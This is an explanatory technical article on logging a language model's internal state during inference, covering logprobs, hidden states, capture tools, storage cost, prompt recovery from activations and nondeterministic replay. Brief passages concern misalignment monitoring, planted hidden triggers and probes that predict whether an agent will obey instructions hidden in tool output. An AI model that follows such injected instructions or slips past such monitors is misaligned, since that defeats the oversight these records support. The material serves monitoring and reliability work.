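# Recording a model's internal state at inference time: what to log and what it shows about reliability

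## What can be recorded while a model runs, and what it might be evidence of

A large language model is a program that extends a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Running a trained model is called inference, and telemetry is data that software collects automatically about a system while it runs. Engineers have long collected telemetry on web services, mostly response times, error rates and processor load. A language model offers much more data, because it computes intermediate numbers for every token it generates, and a program can save them. It is an open question whether someone reading this record later can treat it as evidence that the system was stable and reliable when it acted.

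People record a model's internal state because little can be learned from its text alone. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (Sisodia, 2026) points out that a model can produce fluent, well-formed output that is factually wrong, and that ordinary service monitoring cannot detect this. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of uses for internal data, including classifiers that detect high-stakes conversations with far less compute than a second language model reading the transcript. Yu, Xiong and colleagues built a tool for extracting that data, so they have an interest in the demand for it.

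The most suggestive result in Sisodia's survey comes from Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), who decoded simple propositions from a model's internal numbers, for instance that Greg works as a nurse. The decoded propositions were more faithful than the model's output under malicious prompts, hidden triggers planted in training, and gender bias. This is a reason to record internal state for cases where it disagrees with the output. Such records are less promising for cases where the model has learned something false.

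### One token through the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Take the prompt "Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas in". The software splits it into tokens and looks each one up in a table, the embedding, which supplies a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer first applies attention, which mixes in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called an MLP, which works on each token separately. Both add their result to the vector already there. Leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer computes

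h′ = h + Attention(h, earlier tokens)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The vector h″ is the token's hidden state, or activation, after that layer. A model with 60 layers produces 60 hidden states for every token.

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

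pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here T is the temperature, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. Suppose the vocabulary held only "1492", "1494" and "1529", with logits of 9, 4 and 2. At T = 1 their probabilities are 0.992, 0.007 and 0.001. A token's logprob is the natural logarithm of its probability, about −0.008 for "1492". Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* gives the usual interpretation, that a logprob closer to zero means higher confidence. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. Here it is about 0.05, compared with 1.10 if all three tokens were equally likely.

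The serving software then samples one token at random according to these probabilities, or takes the most probable one if the temperature is zero. It appends the token to the text and runs the model again to get the next. Attention needs certain vectors from every earlier token, so the server stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. Processing the prompt and filling the cache is called prefill, and generating the answer token by token is called decode. A busy server also processes requests from many users together in each pass through the model. The number of requests in a pass is the batch size, which changes with traffic and which users do not see.

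### Five kinds of record

An operator can save something at each stage of this process. From the surface inward, the records are:

1. The transcript, meaning the prompt, the generated text, any tool calls (requests to outside software such as a search engine or a database) and the results that came back.
2. The serving settings, such as the exact model version, temperature, random seed, numerical precision, hardware and batch size.
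3. The output probabilities, either the logprob of each chosen token, perhaps with a few alternatives, or the full set of logits.
4. The hidden states and other internal tensors (arrays of numbers), including attention patterns, MLP outputs and the contents of the KV cache.
5. Scores that someone derives from the rest, for example an answer's average entropy, the distance between its hidden states and those seen in testing, or the output of a probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict a property such as correctness from hidden states.

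Derived scores are the most compact of these and involve the most interpretation. A probe's output of 0.9 depends on the examples used to train the probe, and an operator who discards the hidden states and keeps only the score can't try a better probe on them later. The serving settings contain no information about whether an answer is good, but nobody can run the same computation again without them.

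Access to these records varies widely. Anyone hosting an open model, one with downloadable weights, can in principle collect all of them, though doing so slows the model and takes up storage. Existing software makes some of them awkward to collect. Yu and colleagues report that the generation tools of Hugging Face, a widely used library, return logits, attention patterns and hidden states but not the other internals, and that the fast servers vLLM and SGLang have only limited extraction features. Attention scores are harder still to get because fast attention routines never store them in full, so a host who wants them has to modify those routines. Standard production monitoring covers system health, such as memory use and error logs.

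The developer of a closed model has the same access because it runs the servers. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, for instance, the company's systems monitor GPT-6 Astra asynchronously for misalignment and raise alerts when necessary. Customers who use such a model through an API cannot collect the internal tensors themselves.

Customers who use a hosted model depend on what the provider returns. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for requests, lists optional extras that include search results, the output of code the model ran, logprobs, and the model's reasoning in encrypted form, which a customer can store and send back but cannot read. The list does not include hidden states, and OpenAI does not supply logprobs for its strongest models. Within the GPT-6 family, it accepts logprob requests only when reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and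 GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to omit both logprobs and temperature.

Other providers also restrict access to logprobs. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer, meant mainly for testing, that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software. The layer ignores requests for logprobs or a fixed random seed, and it always leaves the "system fingerprint" empty, the field in which OpenAI identifies the server configuration behind an answer. On older Gemini models, Google let customers request the logprob of each chosen token and of up to 20 alternatives. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, and the reply was that this is intended for the 3.X models. Users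 posting in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* described requests that had worked until that day and then returned an error. Forum posts are weak evidence, but anyone building a monitor on logprobs should assume that a provider can suddenly withdraw them.

Researchers often compare internal signals with output-side information, which is everything available without hidden states: the prompt, the generated text, token probabilities and repeated samples. Customers of leading closed models frequently don't get the token probabilities.

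### Four claims that a record might support

Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas in 1494, but the model in the example above answers "1492" about 99 times in 100 at temperature 1 and every time at temperature 0. Someone with a complete record of one such run could make four different claims about it.

Suppose a model is asked for the date of a famous treaty and wrongly answers 1492. Correct execution is the claim that the hardware and software computed what the model specifies. Assume this is true, with the right weights loaded and no faulty chip. Familiar input is the claim that the input resembles those on which the system was tested, which is probably true of a plain question about a famous treaty. Stability is the claim that the answer would not have changed under resampling or small irrelevant changes, such as a rewording of the question. The answer is stable if the model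 also gives 1492 to every rewording. Correctness is the claim that the answer was right by a standard outside the model, and it is false here even if the other three claims are true.

An answer can also be correct when the run was faulty, when the question was unlike anything in the model's tests, or when another run might give a different answer. A memory fault can disturb the arithmetic without changing which token ranks first, so a faulty run may still produce the right date. A model that splits its probability evenly between 1492 and 1494 will be right on about half its runs, so a log of one run may contain a correct answer that the next run doesn't repeat.

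It is easy to mistake evidence for one claim for evidence for another. The logprob of −0.008 is direct evidence that resampling would give the same token. This run alone can't show whether it is also evidence that the token is right. That depends on how often the model is right when it produces a similar logprob, measured over many questions with known answers.

### Scoring a signal against known answers

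To test whether a recorded signal predicts errors, a researcher collects many outputs, marks each one right or wrong, and compares the marks with the signal. The usual summary is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one. Suppose a detector gives three right answers risk scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two wrong answers scores of 0.5 and 0.9. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

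AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers. Dividing every score by ten would leave it at 0.83, but the scores would then be useless as probabilities. Calibration is the agreement between the stated probability and the actual frequency of being right. If a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 answers and 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 points on that group. A well-calibrated model can still fail to rank answers usefully. If a model is right 80% of the time and assigns 80% confidence to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, and its AUROC is 0.5 (counting ties as half).

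Neither number measures how often a warning is correct, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of all outputs that are wrong. If a detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 40 wrong answers and 95 right ones, so only 30% of its warnings are correct. If 300 of the 1,000 are wrong, the same detector, with the same AUROC, flags 240 wrong answers and 70 right ones, so 77% of its warnings are correct.

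The base rate also limits how much the absence of a flag can show. In the first case, the detector leaves 865 answers unflagged, and 855 of those (98.8%) are right. Because 95% of all the answers were right, the fair measure of the detector's contribution is the increase from 95% to 98.8%.

### Reliability in measurable parts

An agent is a system in which a language model carries out tasks through tools. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows from aviation, nuclear and automotive engineering to divide agent reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics. Consistency is whether repeated runs of a task agree in outcome, steps and cost. Robustness is whether performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions. Predictability is how well the agent's confidence matches its success, and safety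 is how often it breaks constraints and how much harm follows.

The treaty problem appears in the scheme's formula for outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task in a fraction p of its runs, its score is (2p − 1)². Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Zero successes also score 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The metric measures a form of stability, not correctness. The scheme has no separate metric for two of the four claims, correct execution and familiar input, and none of its twelve metrics requires a hidden state.

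Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over about two years, on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, with five runs per task. Overall reliability improved only slightly over that period, even as accuracy rose, and outcome consistency stayed low. They also asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, while AUROC generally rose on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. A newer model's stated confidence may therefore be closer to its actual success rate on average without being any better at distinguishing the tasks it got wrong from those it got right.

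The headline predictability score can hide an agent's inability to tell its failures from its successes. The score is one minus the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and always states 90% confidence would score 0.91, even though its confidence is the same whether it succeeds or fails. An operator deciding which outputs to send for human review would do better to look at AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates successes from failures.

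All these figures also depend on how the tasks are graded. Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26. Calibration was among the measures that improved most on this clean set compared with the full one. A wrong answer key makes an agent that confidently solves a task look overconfident, and it makes a detector that correctly leaves the answer unflagged look as if it missed an error.

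## Capturing internal signals and paying to keep them

Serving engines such as vLLM and SGLang get much of their speed from techniques that make hidden states difficult to record. They keep data on the GPU, the processor that does the model's arithmetic, and overwrite it as soon as the next step no longer needs it. They also involve the rest of the computer as little as possible. A recorder has to hold data for longer and move it off the GPU, which slows serving and takes up disk space. Recording also creates a privacy risk for operators, because hidden states can reveal the user's text.

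### Why fast serving makes capture difficult

A GPU runs small programs called kernels, each of which does one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Writing a kernel's result to the GPU's main memory and reading it back for the next kernel takes time, so engineers fuse several operations into one kernel. The fused kernel keeps its intermediate numbers in a small, fast memory on the chip. A recorder can't copy them because they never reach main memory.

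Attention is the main example. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel, and for a text of N tokens each head computes an N × N table of scores, which determine how much weight tokens place on one another. Most engines use a fused routine, FlashAttention, that processes the table block by block, adding each block's contribution to the output and discarding the scores. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *OrigaMI*, point out that a token's final weight depends on a sum over the whole row. That sum is available only after the last block, when FlashAttention has already discarded the earlier scores.

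Engines also fix their sequence of operations in advance. Normally the computer's main processor, the CPU, launches each kernel individually, and the small delays add up. A CUDA graph is a recording of the whole sequence that the GPU can replay with little help from the CPU. According to *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026), the operations and the tensors' shapes and memory addresses must stay the same between replays, and only the values may change. *Breaking the Ice* (2026) reports that vLLM makes these recordings at start-up by running a dummy pass, and that it needs a separate one for each batch size. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) found that CUDA graphs removed about 3 milliseconds from each step, a fifth of the total, when an NVIDIA H100 GPU ran a 7-billion-parameter model with one request at a time.

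Developers usually inspect a PyTorch model by attaching a forward hook, a Python function that runs whenever a chosen part of the model finishes. The hook runs on the CPU, so it can't run inside a replayed graph, and the engine has to go back to launching kernels one at a time.

GPU memory is scarce too. After loading the weights, engines give most of the remaining memory to the KV cache, whose size limits how many requests the server can process at once. Yu and colleagues ran out of GPU memory at a batch size of 64 when they used Hugging Face's built-in option for returning hidden states, which keeps them on the GPU until the whole batch has finished.

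Finally, the data has to move from the GPU to the computer's main memory, usually over a PCIe link. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, each with a hidden state of 4,096 two-byte numbers, so the hidden states for one token take up 295 KB. A server processing 10,000 tokens a second would have to move about 3 GB every second. The load is heaviest during prefill because a single pass covers many tokens of each request.

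### How DMI-Lib moves data from the GPU to a database

DMI-Lib, the tool that Yu and colleagues released in May 2026, keeps the CUDA graph and moves the slow work out of it. A developer adds a hook point to the model with two lines of code. The hook point, which PyTorch treats as part of the model, only launches a kernel that copies the tensor at that point into reserved GPU memory. The copy needs no Python callback, so the engine can include it in the CUDA graph. The model continues with the original tensor.

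The reserved area is a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory that the program fills from start to end and then reuses from the start. After each copy, the GPU writes a short descriptor to a second ring that the CPU can read with little overhead. The descriptor gives the data's position and length and signals that the data is ready, but it doesn't identify the request or the layer. The CPU can determine in advance which hook points will fire and in what order, so it keeps the request and layer details in its own queue and matches them to the data later.

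A CPU thread keeps checking for new descriptors. When enough data is ready, the thread copies a batch across PCIe while the GPU runs the next computation. A second thread moves the data into ordinary memory to free the transfer space. The exporter then rebuilds each tensor, splits it by request and token, and writes it to a database.

If the hook points produce data faster than PCIe can carry it, the buffer fills up. A larger buffer delays this but can't prevent it. Users can reduce the load beforehand by switching off some hook points, which removes their copies from the graph. If the buffer still fills, the default policy makes the engine wait while it empties, so the record is complete but the model runs more slowly. Users can instead choose the "best-effort" policy, which keeps the model running and has DMI-Lib drop the data for some requests in the batch, either the most recent arrivals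 or those that don't match a pattern the user has set.

Dropped data can mislead later readers of the log because the gaps are not random. They occur when the server is busiest, and dropping recent arrivals favours requests already close to finishing. If the model makes more errors on long requests, for example, an error rate computed from the surviving records could be wrong. The log should at least list the requests DMI-Lib dropped, so readers can see where it is incomplete.

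### What capture costs in speed

Yu and colleagues tested DMI-Lib on Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, using one H100 for the main comparisons. In offline tests, they ran 500 requests through Hugging Face's software as a fixed batch job. With seven hook points per layer, DMI-Lib added 0.4–6.8% overhead, compared with 34–60% for ordinary PyTorch hooks and 54–71% for NNsight, a research library for inspecting models. In online tests on vLLM, with requests arriving at random times, DMI-Lib's overhead averaged about 6% at moderate load.

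In a smaller test on Qwen3-1.7B, DMI-Lib added 1.4% overhead to prefill and 5.1% to a decode step. When Yu and colleagues replaced the ring buffer with Python callbacks, the overhead rose to 22% and 64%, almost all of it from computation. Losing the optimized execution path therefore added far more overhead than transferring the data did. The ring buffer takes up little memory. A 2 GB buffer reduced the largest Qwen3-14B batch that fit on the GPU from 124 requests to 116.

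These figures leave out some of the overhead of keeping a permanent record, because the main tests kept the database in memory. In a separate run on Qwen3-4B, writing to disk made the job about 5% longer than capture without a database. The figures also apply only when recording a moderate amount. In a prefill-only test, a small set of hook points added 13–32% overhead. Turning on all 325 added 575–726%, making the job take roughly seven to eight times as long. PyTorch hooks were still slower, at 807%. When DMI-Lib dropped some requests from the record, its overhead fell from 692% to 56%.

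The full set of 325 included attention scores, which Yu and colleagues could capture only by switching to a slower, unfused attention routine. Attention scores also take up a lot of space. For a 1,000-token prompt, each head produces a million scores, so even Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 28 layers of 16 heads, produces 448 million, or about 0.9 GB at two bytes each.

Other methods capture some of the scores with less overhead. Blum and colleagues modified FlashAttention to keep only scores above a threshold. A token's attention weights add up to 1, so at most 100 of them can exceed 0.01, however long the text is. On prompts of about 16,000 tokens, this version cut throughput by 5.2%, compared with 19.9% for recomputing the scores. If its buffer overflows, it marks that request's output as incomplete. However, it discards attention spread thinly over many tokens. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang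 and colleagues, 2026) describes a plug-in that saves queries and keys, the vectors used to compute attention scores, and recomputes the scores for selected heads afterwards.

Yu and colleagues' comparison with rival tools is partly out of date because vLLM Hook has since changed. At one request per second, the earlier version took 10 to 15 times as long as plain vLLM to produce a first token, because it copied data synchronously and prevented the engine from replaying CUDA graphs. The November 2026 version builds capture into the CUDA graphs by default, and Ko and colleagues describe the remaining overhead on decoding as small.

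vLLM itself has been able to save hidden states since version 0.18.0. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that the engine could already pass hidden states to a "draft" model, a small model that guesses upcoming tokens to speed up generation. The new feature installs a fake draft model that only stores what it receives. It saves hidden states for the prompt but not for the answer, which makes it unsuitable for studying how an answer developed. The first version held up the engine while it wrote to disk. The later documentation, vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, describes writing in the background, but operators must turn off chunked prefill, the technique of processing a long prompt in several pieces.

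DMI-Lib's developers compared it with vLLM's hidden-state extraction on Qwen3-4B. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* counts 37 hidden-state tensors per request for vLLM and about 438 captures per pass for DMI-Lib, or 13 times as much data per token. In ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*, a prefill test on one A100 GPU that excluded storage, DMI-Lib's overhead was 15 to 17 times lower than vLLM's at larger batch sizes. At a batch size of 1, DMI-Lib's overhead was 14.0% against vLLM's 20.4%, well above the 6% in DMI-Lib's headline results. The developers describe the tool as a research preview on their code page, ProjectDMX's *DMI*, and list support for only a few model families.

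An operator can avoid most of the transfer by computing a score on the GPU and exporting only the result, which for a probe is typically a few bytes per request. Blum and colleagues built OrigaMI, an extension of vLLM, to do this. They ran nine small programs, some that read hidden states and some that changed them, on models of up to 123 billion parameters. Running one program at a time reduced throughput by 1.84% on average, and running six together on Llama-3.1-8B reduced it by 9.7%. This is probably the most practical design for continuous monitoring, but the operator has to decide what to compute before anything goes wrong.

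### Hooks that change the output

Capturing a tensor can also change the computation. Yu and colleagues tested one type of hook point at a time on Qwen3-0.6B in vLLM, and most types left the output identical to the last bit. Hooks on the queries and keys changed the output in bfloat16, a two-byte number format, but not with four-byte numbers.

The likely cause is rounding. A fused kernel can hold an intermediate result in four bytes until the kernel finishes. A hook in the middle forces the GPU to write that result to memory in the model's two-byte format, and the next operation reads the rounded value. Between 1 and 2, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 1/128, so 1.003 becomes 1. Such differences rarely matter, but if two tokens have almost equal logits, a small change can reverse their order, and all the text after that point may be different.

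If the hooks are always on, the record accurately describes the system that acted, because that system includes the hooks. A claim of correct execution is weaker if the operator tested the model without hooks and deployed it with them, or if an investigator adds hooks afterwards and assumes the numbers will match the original run. Blum and colleagues report that OrigaMI's output is token-for-token identical to plain vLLM's unless a program deliberately changes the hidden states. That is a weaker guarantee than bitwise identity, since slightly different logits can produce the same tokens.

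### How much space the records take

The size of a hidden-state record is easy to calculate. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers, and each hidden state contains 8,192 numbers. At two bytes a number, one token takes

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes

or 1.31 MB. A request of 1,000 tokens, counting both prompt and answer, takes 1.31 GB. A service that handles a million such requests a day produces 1.31 petabytes (PB) a day, an average of 15 GB per second. Schmitt-Ulms uses the same formula for a smaller case: four layers of Qwen3-8B over a sequence of about 8,000 tokens come to 268 MB.

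Other records are much smaller. The model's vocabulary has just over 128,000 tokens, so a full set of logits at two bytes each takes about 257 KB. The top 20 logprobs take 160 bytes, with four bytes for each token's ID and four for its logprob. One probe score takes four bytes.

| Record | Per token | Per 1,000-token request | Per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, all 80 layers | 1.31 MB | 1.31 GB | 1.31 PB |
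| Full logits | 257 KB | 257 MB | 257 TB |
| Hidden states, one layer | 16.4 KB | 16.4 MB | 16.4 TB |
| Hidden state, one layer, last token only | – | 16.4 KB | 16.4 GB |
| Top 20 logprobs | 160 bytes | 160 KB | 160 GB |
| One probe score for every token | 4 bytes | 4 KB | 4 GB |
| The text, as token identifiers | 4 bytes | 4 KB | 4 GB |

The full hidden states take up about 330,000 times as much space as the text, and some tools can capture more than hidden states. DMI-Lib's broader set of tensors would come to about 17 PB a day if its ratio of 13 to 1 on Qwen3-4B also held for this model.

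Researchers have stored activations on this scale, but to train other networks rather than to log a service. Google DeepMind trained one such set of networks, Gemma Scope, on the activations of its Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that, for 8 billion tokens, activations from one point in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model took about 100 TB, and those from every recorded point in the 2-billion and 9-billion models took about 19 PB. Both figures are based on four bytes per number. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 PB for the successor, Gemma Scope 2. The 70B service in the example would store more than that in 84 days.

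*Gemma Scope* also reports that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. Storage therefore suits researchers who reread the whole dataset every time they train a network. But someone investigating an incident might need only one record in a million. If storage costs a tenth as much as regeneration, regenerating only the needed records is cheaper when they make up less than a tenth of the total, provided that replay reproduces the original states.

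### Storing less, and what is lost

Keeping one layer instead of 80 reduces a day's record from 1.31 PB to 16.4 TB, and also keeping only the last token of each request reduces it to 16.4 GB, which is enough for some monitors. Ko and colleagues' plug-in comes with a probe that reads the last prompt token at one layer and estimates the risk of a made-up answer before the model starts writing. Another probe estimates whether an agent's next action will follow an instruction hidden in a tool's output. The project's page, *vLLM Hook*, reports that the delay from last-token capture doesn't increase with prompt length.

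If an operator saves the hidden state from only one layer and the useful signal turns out to be in another, they can't recover it from that record or use the record to study how the state changed from layer to layer. A record from the end of the prompt also doesn't show where a long answer went wrong.

An operator can instead keep full records for a sample of requests. A random 1% sample takes 13.1 TB a day and is good for estimating averages, such as how often a probe raises an alarm. It is poor for investigating individual incidents, because it has a 99% chance of missing any given one. The operator could keep every request of a certain kind, such as those that involve a payment, but that sample would not represent the rest of the traffic. Keeping a small random sample as well would let the operator estimate averages across all traffic, at some extra cost.

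Lower precision saves less space. The record shrinks to half its size if each number is stored in one byte instead of two, and to a quarter if each is stored in half a byte. Rounding makes it impossible to check whether a later run matches exactly. It may also affect a probe trained on unrounded states, so the operator should measure the probe's AUROC on rounded states before discarding the originals.

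Sparse autoencoders can save far more storage. These networks, the kind in Gemma Scope, learn to approximate a hidden state as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. For Gemma-2-9B, *HalluSAE* (2026) used dictionaries of 131,072 features, of which about 31 were active for a typical token. Storing each active feature's index and strength in six bytes takes 186 bytes per token per layer. The full hidden state has 3,584 numbers and takes 7,168 bytes, about 39 times as much.

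However, the approximation loses anything the dictionary doesn't cover. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the published dictionaries for Gemma and Llama exclude tokens that mark the start or end of a text. Those for Qwen exclude unusually large activations, with no stated cutoff. A compressed record may therefore be unreliable at those positions, and perhaps on other unusual inputs, which are often the ones an investigator cares about.

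Sparse autoencoders also slow the model. In Blum and colleagues' tests, running one on a single layer increased the time between tokens by 2.6–9.1%, and running them on five layers increased it by 13.5–42.8%. On a 70B model, five of them took up 11.5 GB on each of four GPUs, leaving less room for the KV cache. An operator could avoid this by saving hidden states temporarily and compressing them on other machines, but would have to move the uncompressed states off the GPU.

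Some operators want only aggregate statistics. In the vLLM forum thread *Is there a hook/flag to capture activation statistics during inference*, ManikandanB asked for running maxima, averages and histograms of activations because their organization could not retain customers' prompts or answers. No one who replied identified a built-in option. Such statistics take almost no space and might show that inputs in general have drifted from those in testing, but they can't show anything about a particular answer because they don't keep a separate record of it.

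### Recovering the prompt from hidden states

Someone who has the model's weights can turn its hidden states back into text, so an operator who may not keep prompts does not avoid the problem by keeping hidden states instead. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that under standard training, two different prompts almost never lead to exactly the same final hidden state. Here "almost never" means that weights producing such a match exist, but a model with randomly initialized weights has zero probability of ending up with them.

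The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but real computers round numbers, so Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in real models. They compared the final states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that transformers are not invertible in the strict sense, because their components can map different vectors to the same result. They are invertible if inputs are limited to real sequences of tokens, which is the case that matters for a log of users' prompts.

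SIPIT, Nikolaou and colleagues' method for recovering a prompt, needs the hidden state of every token at one layer. The first token's hidden state depends on that token alone, so the program tries candidate tokens until one produces the recorded state. The second state depends on the first two tokens, but the program has already recovered the first, so it only has to find the second. It recovers the remaining tokens the same way. In the worst case it tries the whole vocabulary at every position, but it uses gradients (which show how to change the input to get closer to the recorded state) to pick likely candidates first.

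On GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, SIPIT recovered every token of 100 20-token prompts, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. It also recovered every token of 10-token prompts from 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, after trying less than 0.22% of the vocabulary on average. The Llama prompts took about nine minutes each on one GPU. At that rate, a 1,000-token prompt would take around 15 hours, which is too slow to read an entire log but fast enough to target one person.

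Operators should therefore protect full hidden states as carefully as prompts, with the same access limits and deletion dates. If an operator deletes a user's text but keeps the hidden states, the text can still be recovered from them. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that data-protection duties should apply equally to both, though this is not a regulator's ruling. In 2024 the Hamburg data protection commissioner doubted that a model's weights contain personal data, but that opinion concerned training data and did not address hidden states from users' requests.

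Keeping smaller records lowers the privacy risk but doesn't necessarily remove it. The proof implies that even the last token's state identifies the whole prompt, although Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery of the prompt from that state to future work. Someone with a short list of possible prompts could run each one and look for a match. This might reveal a patient's name if the prompt is a standard letter and only the name varies.

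Rounding isn't dependable protection either. Nikolaou and colleagues show that SIPIT still works if the error in each state is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. Rounding coarse enough to prevent this might also make the stored states useless for probes. Logprobs carry some risk too, since Nazir and colleagues (2025, cited by Nikolaou and colleagues) approximately reconstructed prompts from sequences of them. A single four-byte probe score is too small to hold a prompt, but it can still be sensitive if, for instance, the probe detects signs of mental illness and the score is stored with the user's name.

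## Reproducing a recorded state by running the model again

An operator can avoid storing petabytes of hidden states by keeping the text and settings of each request and running the model again when someone needs the states. This method, called replay, requires the second run to produce the same numbers as the first. On an ordinary server, the numbers often differ between runs, even at temperature zero.

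### Why the same prompt can give different numbers

Computers store a model's numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 = 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which eight numbers that should add up to zero produced 102 different sums over 10,000 random orderings.

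A model's matrix multiplications add up thousands of products, and a GPU kernel divides this work among many cores. With a large batch, the kernel can give each core whole sums to compute. Doing the same with a small batch would leave many cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum into parts, give the parts to different cores and add the partial results at the end. The order of addition, and so the rounding, depends on how many other requests are in the batch.

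Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argues that variation between runs rarely comes from the GPU adding its cores' results in the unpredictable order they arrive, though this is a common explanation. When its researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit. A server would also repeat its answers if it processed exactly the same requests in the same batches. Users can't see the other requests, so the variation looks random to them. This helps record-keeping, because an operator can log the batch size but could hardly log the order in which thousands of cores finished.

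The software version and the type of GPU also affect whether a rerun reproduces the recorded state. NVIDIA's libraries choose a kernel according to the shape of the data, and a new version may choose a different kernel for the same shape. GPU generations differ in how many products their matrix units add at once and in how they approximate functions such as the exponential. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) compared versions of CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU software, on A100 GPUs. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B by 1–5%, but moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing.

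### How rounding differences change the text

Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The lab then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each token in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

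Once two runs of the same prompt produce different tokens, their texts rarely match again for long. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then repeated them on a server handling several at once. The two versions of an answer often matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but in most answers almost no tokens matched between the first difference and the second. Long answers give a model more chances to diverge, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the problem is worst in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can change the whole chain of reasoning.

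A log that gives the temperature as zero is therefore not evidence that the model would have given the same answer a minute later.

### A noisy reading and a changed input

Rounding can affect a probe in two ways. The probe may read slightly different numbers for the same text, or the model may write different text, so the probe reads the hidden states of different words. Khatri (2026) measured the two effects separately in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*.

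Khatri ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, in float32, which takes four bytes per number, and in bfloat16 and float16, which take two. Khatri left out Gemma in float16 because its activations overflowed. The study used 768 probes to predict whether a film review was positive or a text message was spam. Khatri trained each probe on hidden states produced at a batch size of 4 in one format, then tested it on states from the other settings. Some probes used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and others used the state at the 5th, 10th or 20th generated token. For the main comparison, Khatri applied the same probe to two runs of each example and counted how often its prediction changed.

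| Token the probe reads | Verdicts changed, all examples | Generated tokens matched | Generated tokens diverged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

At the prompt, where both runs had the same text, 0.076% of verdicts changed. At the 20th generated token, 12.9% changed if the two runs had generated different tokens, but only 0.15% changed if their tokens matched. Rounding therefore changed verdicts mainly by changing the generated text.

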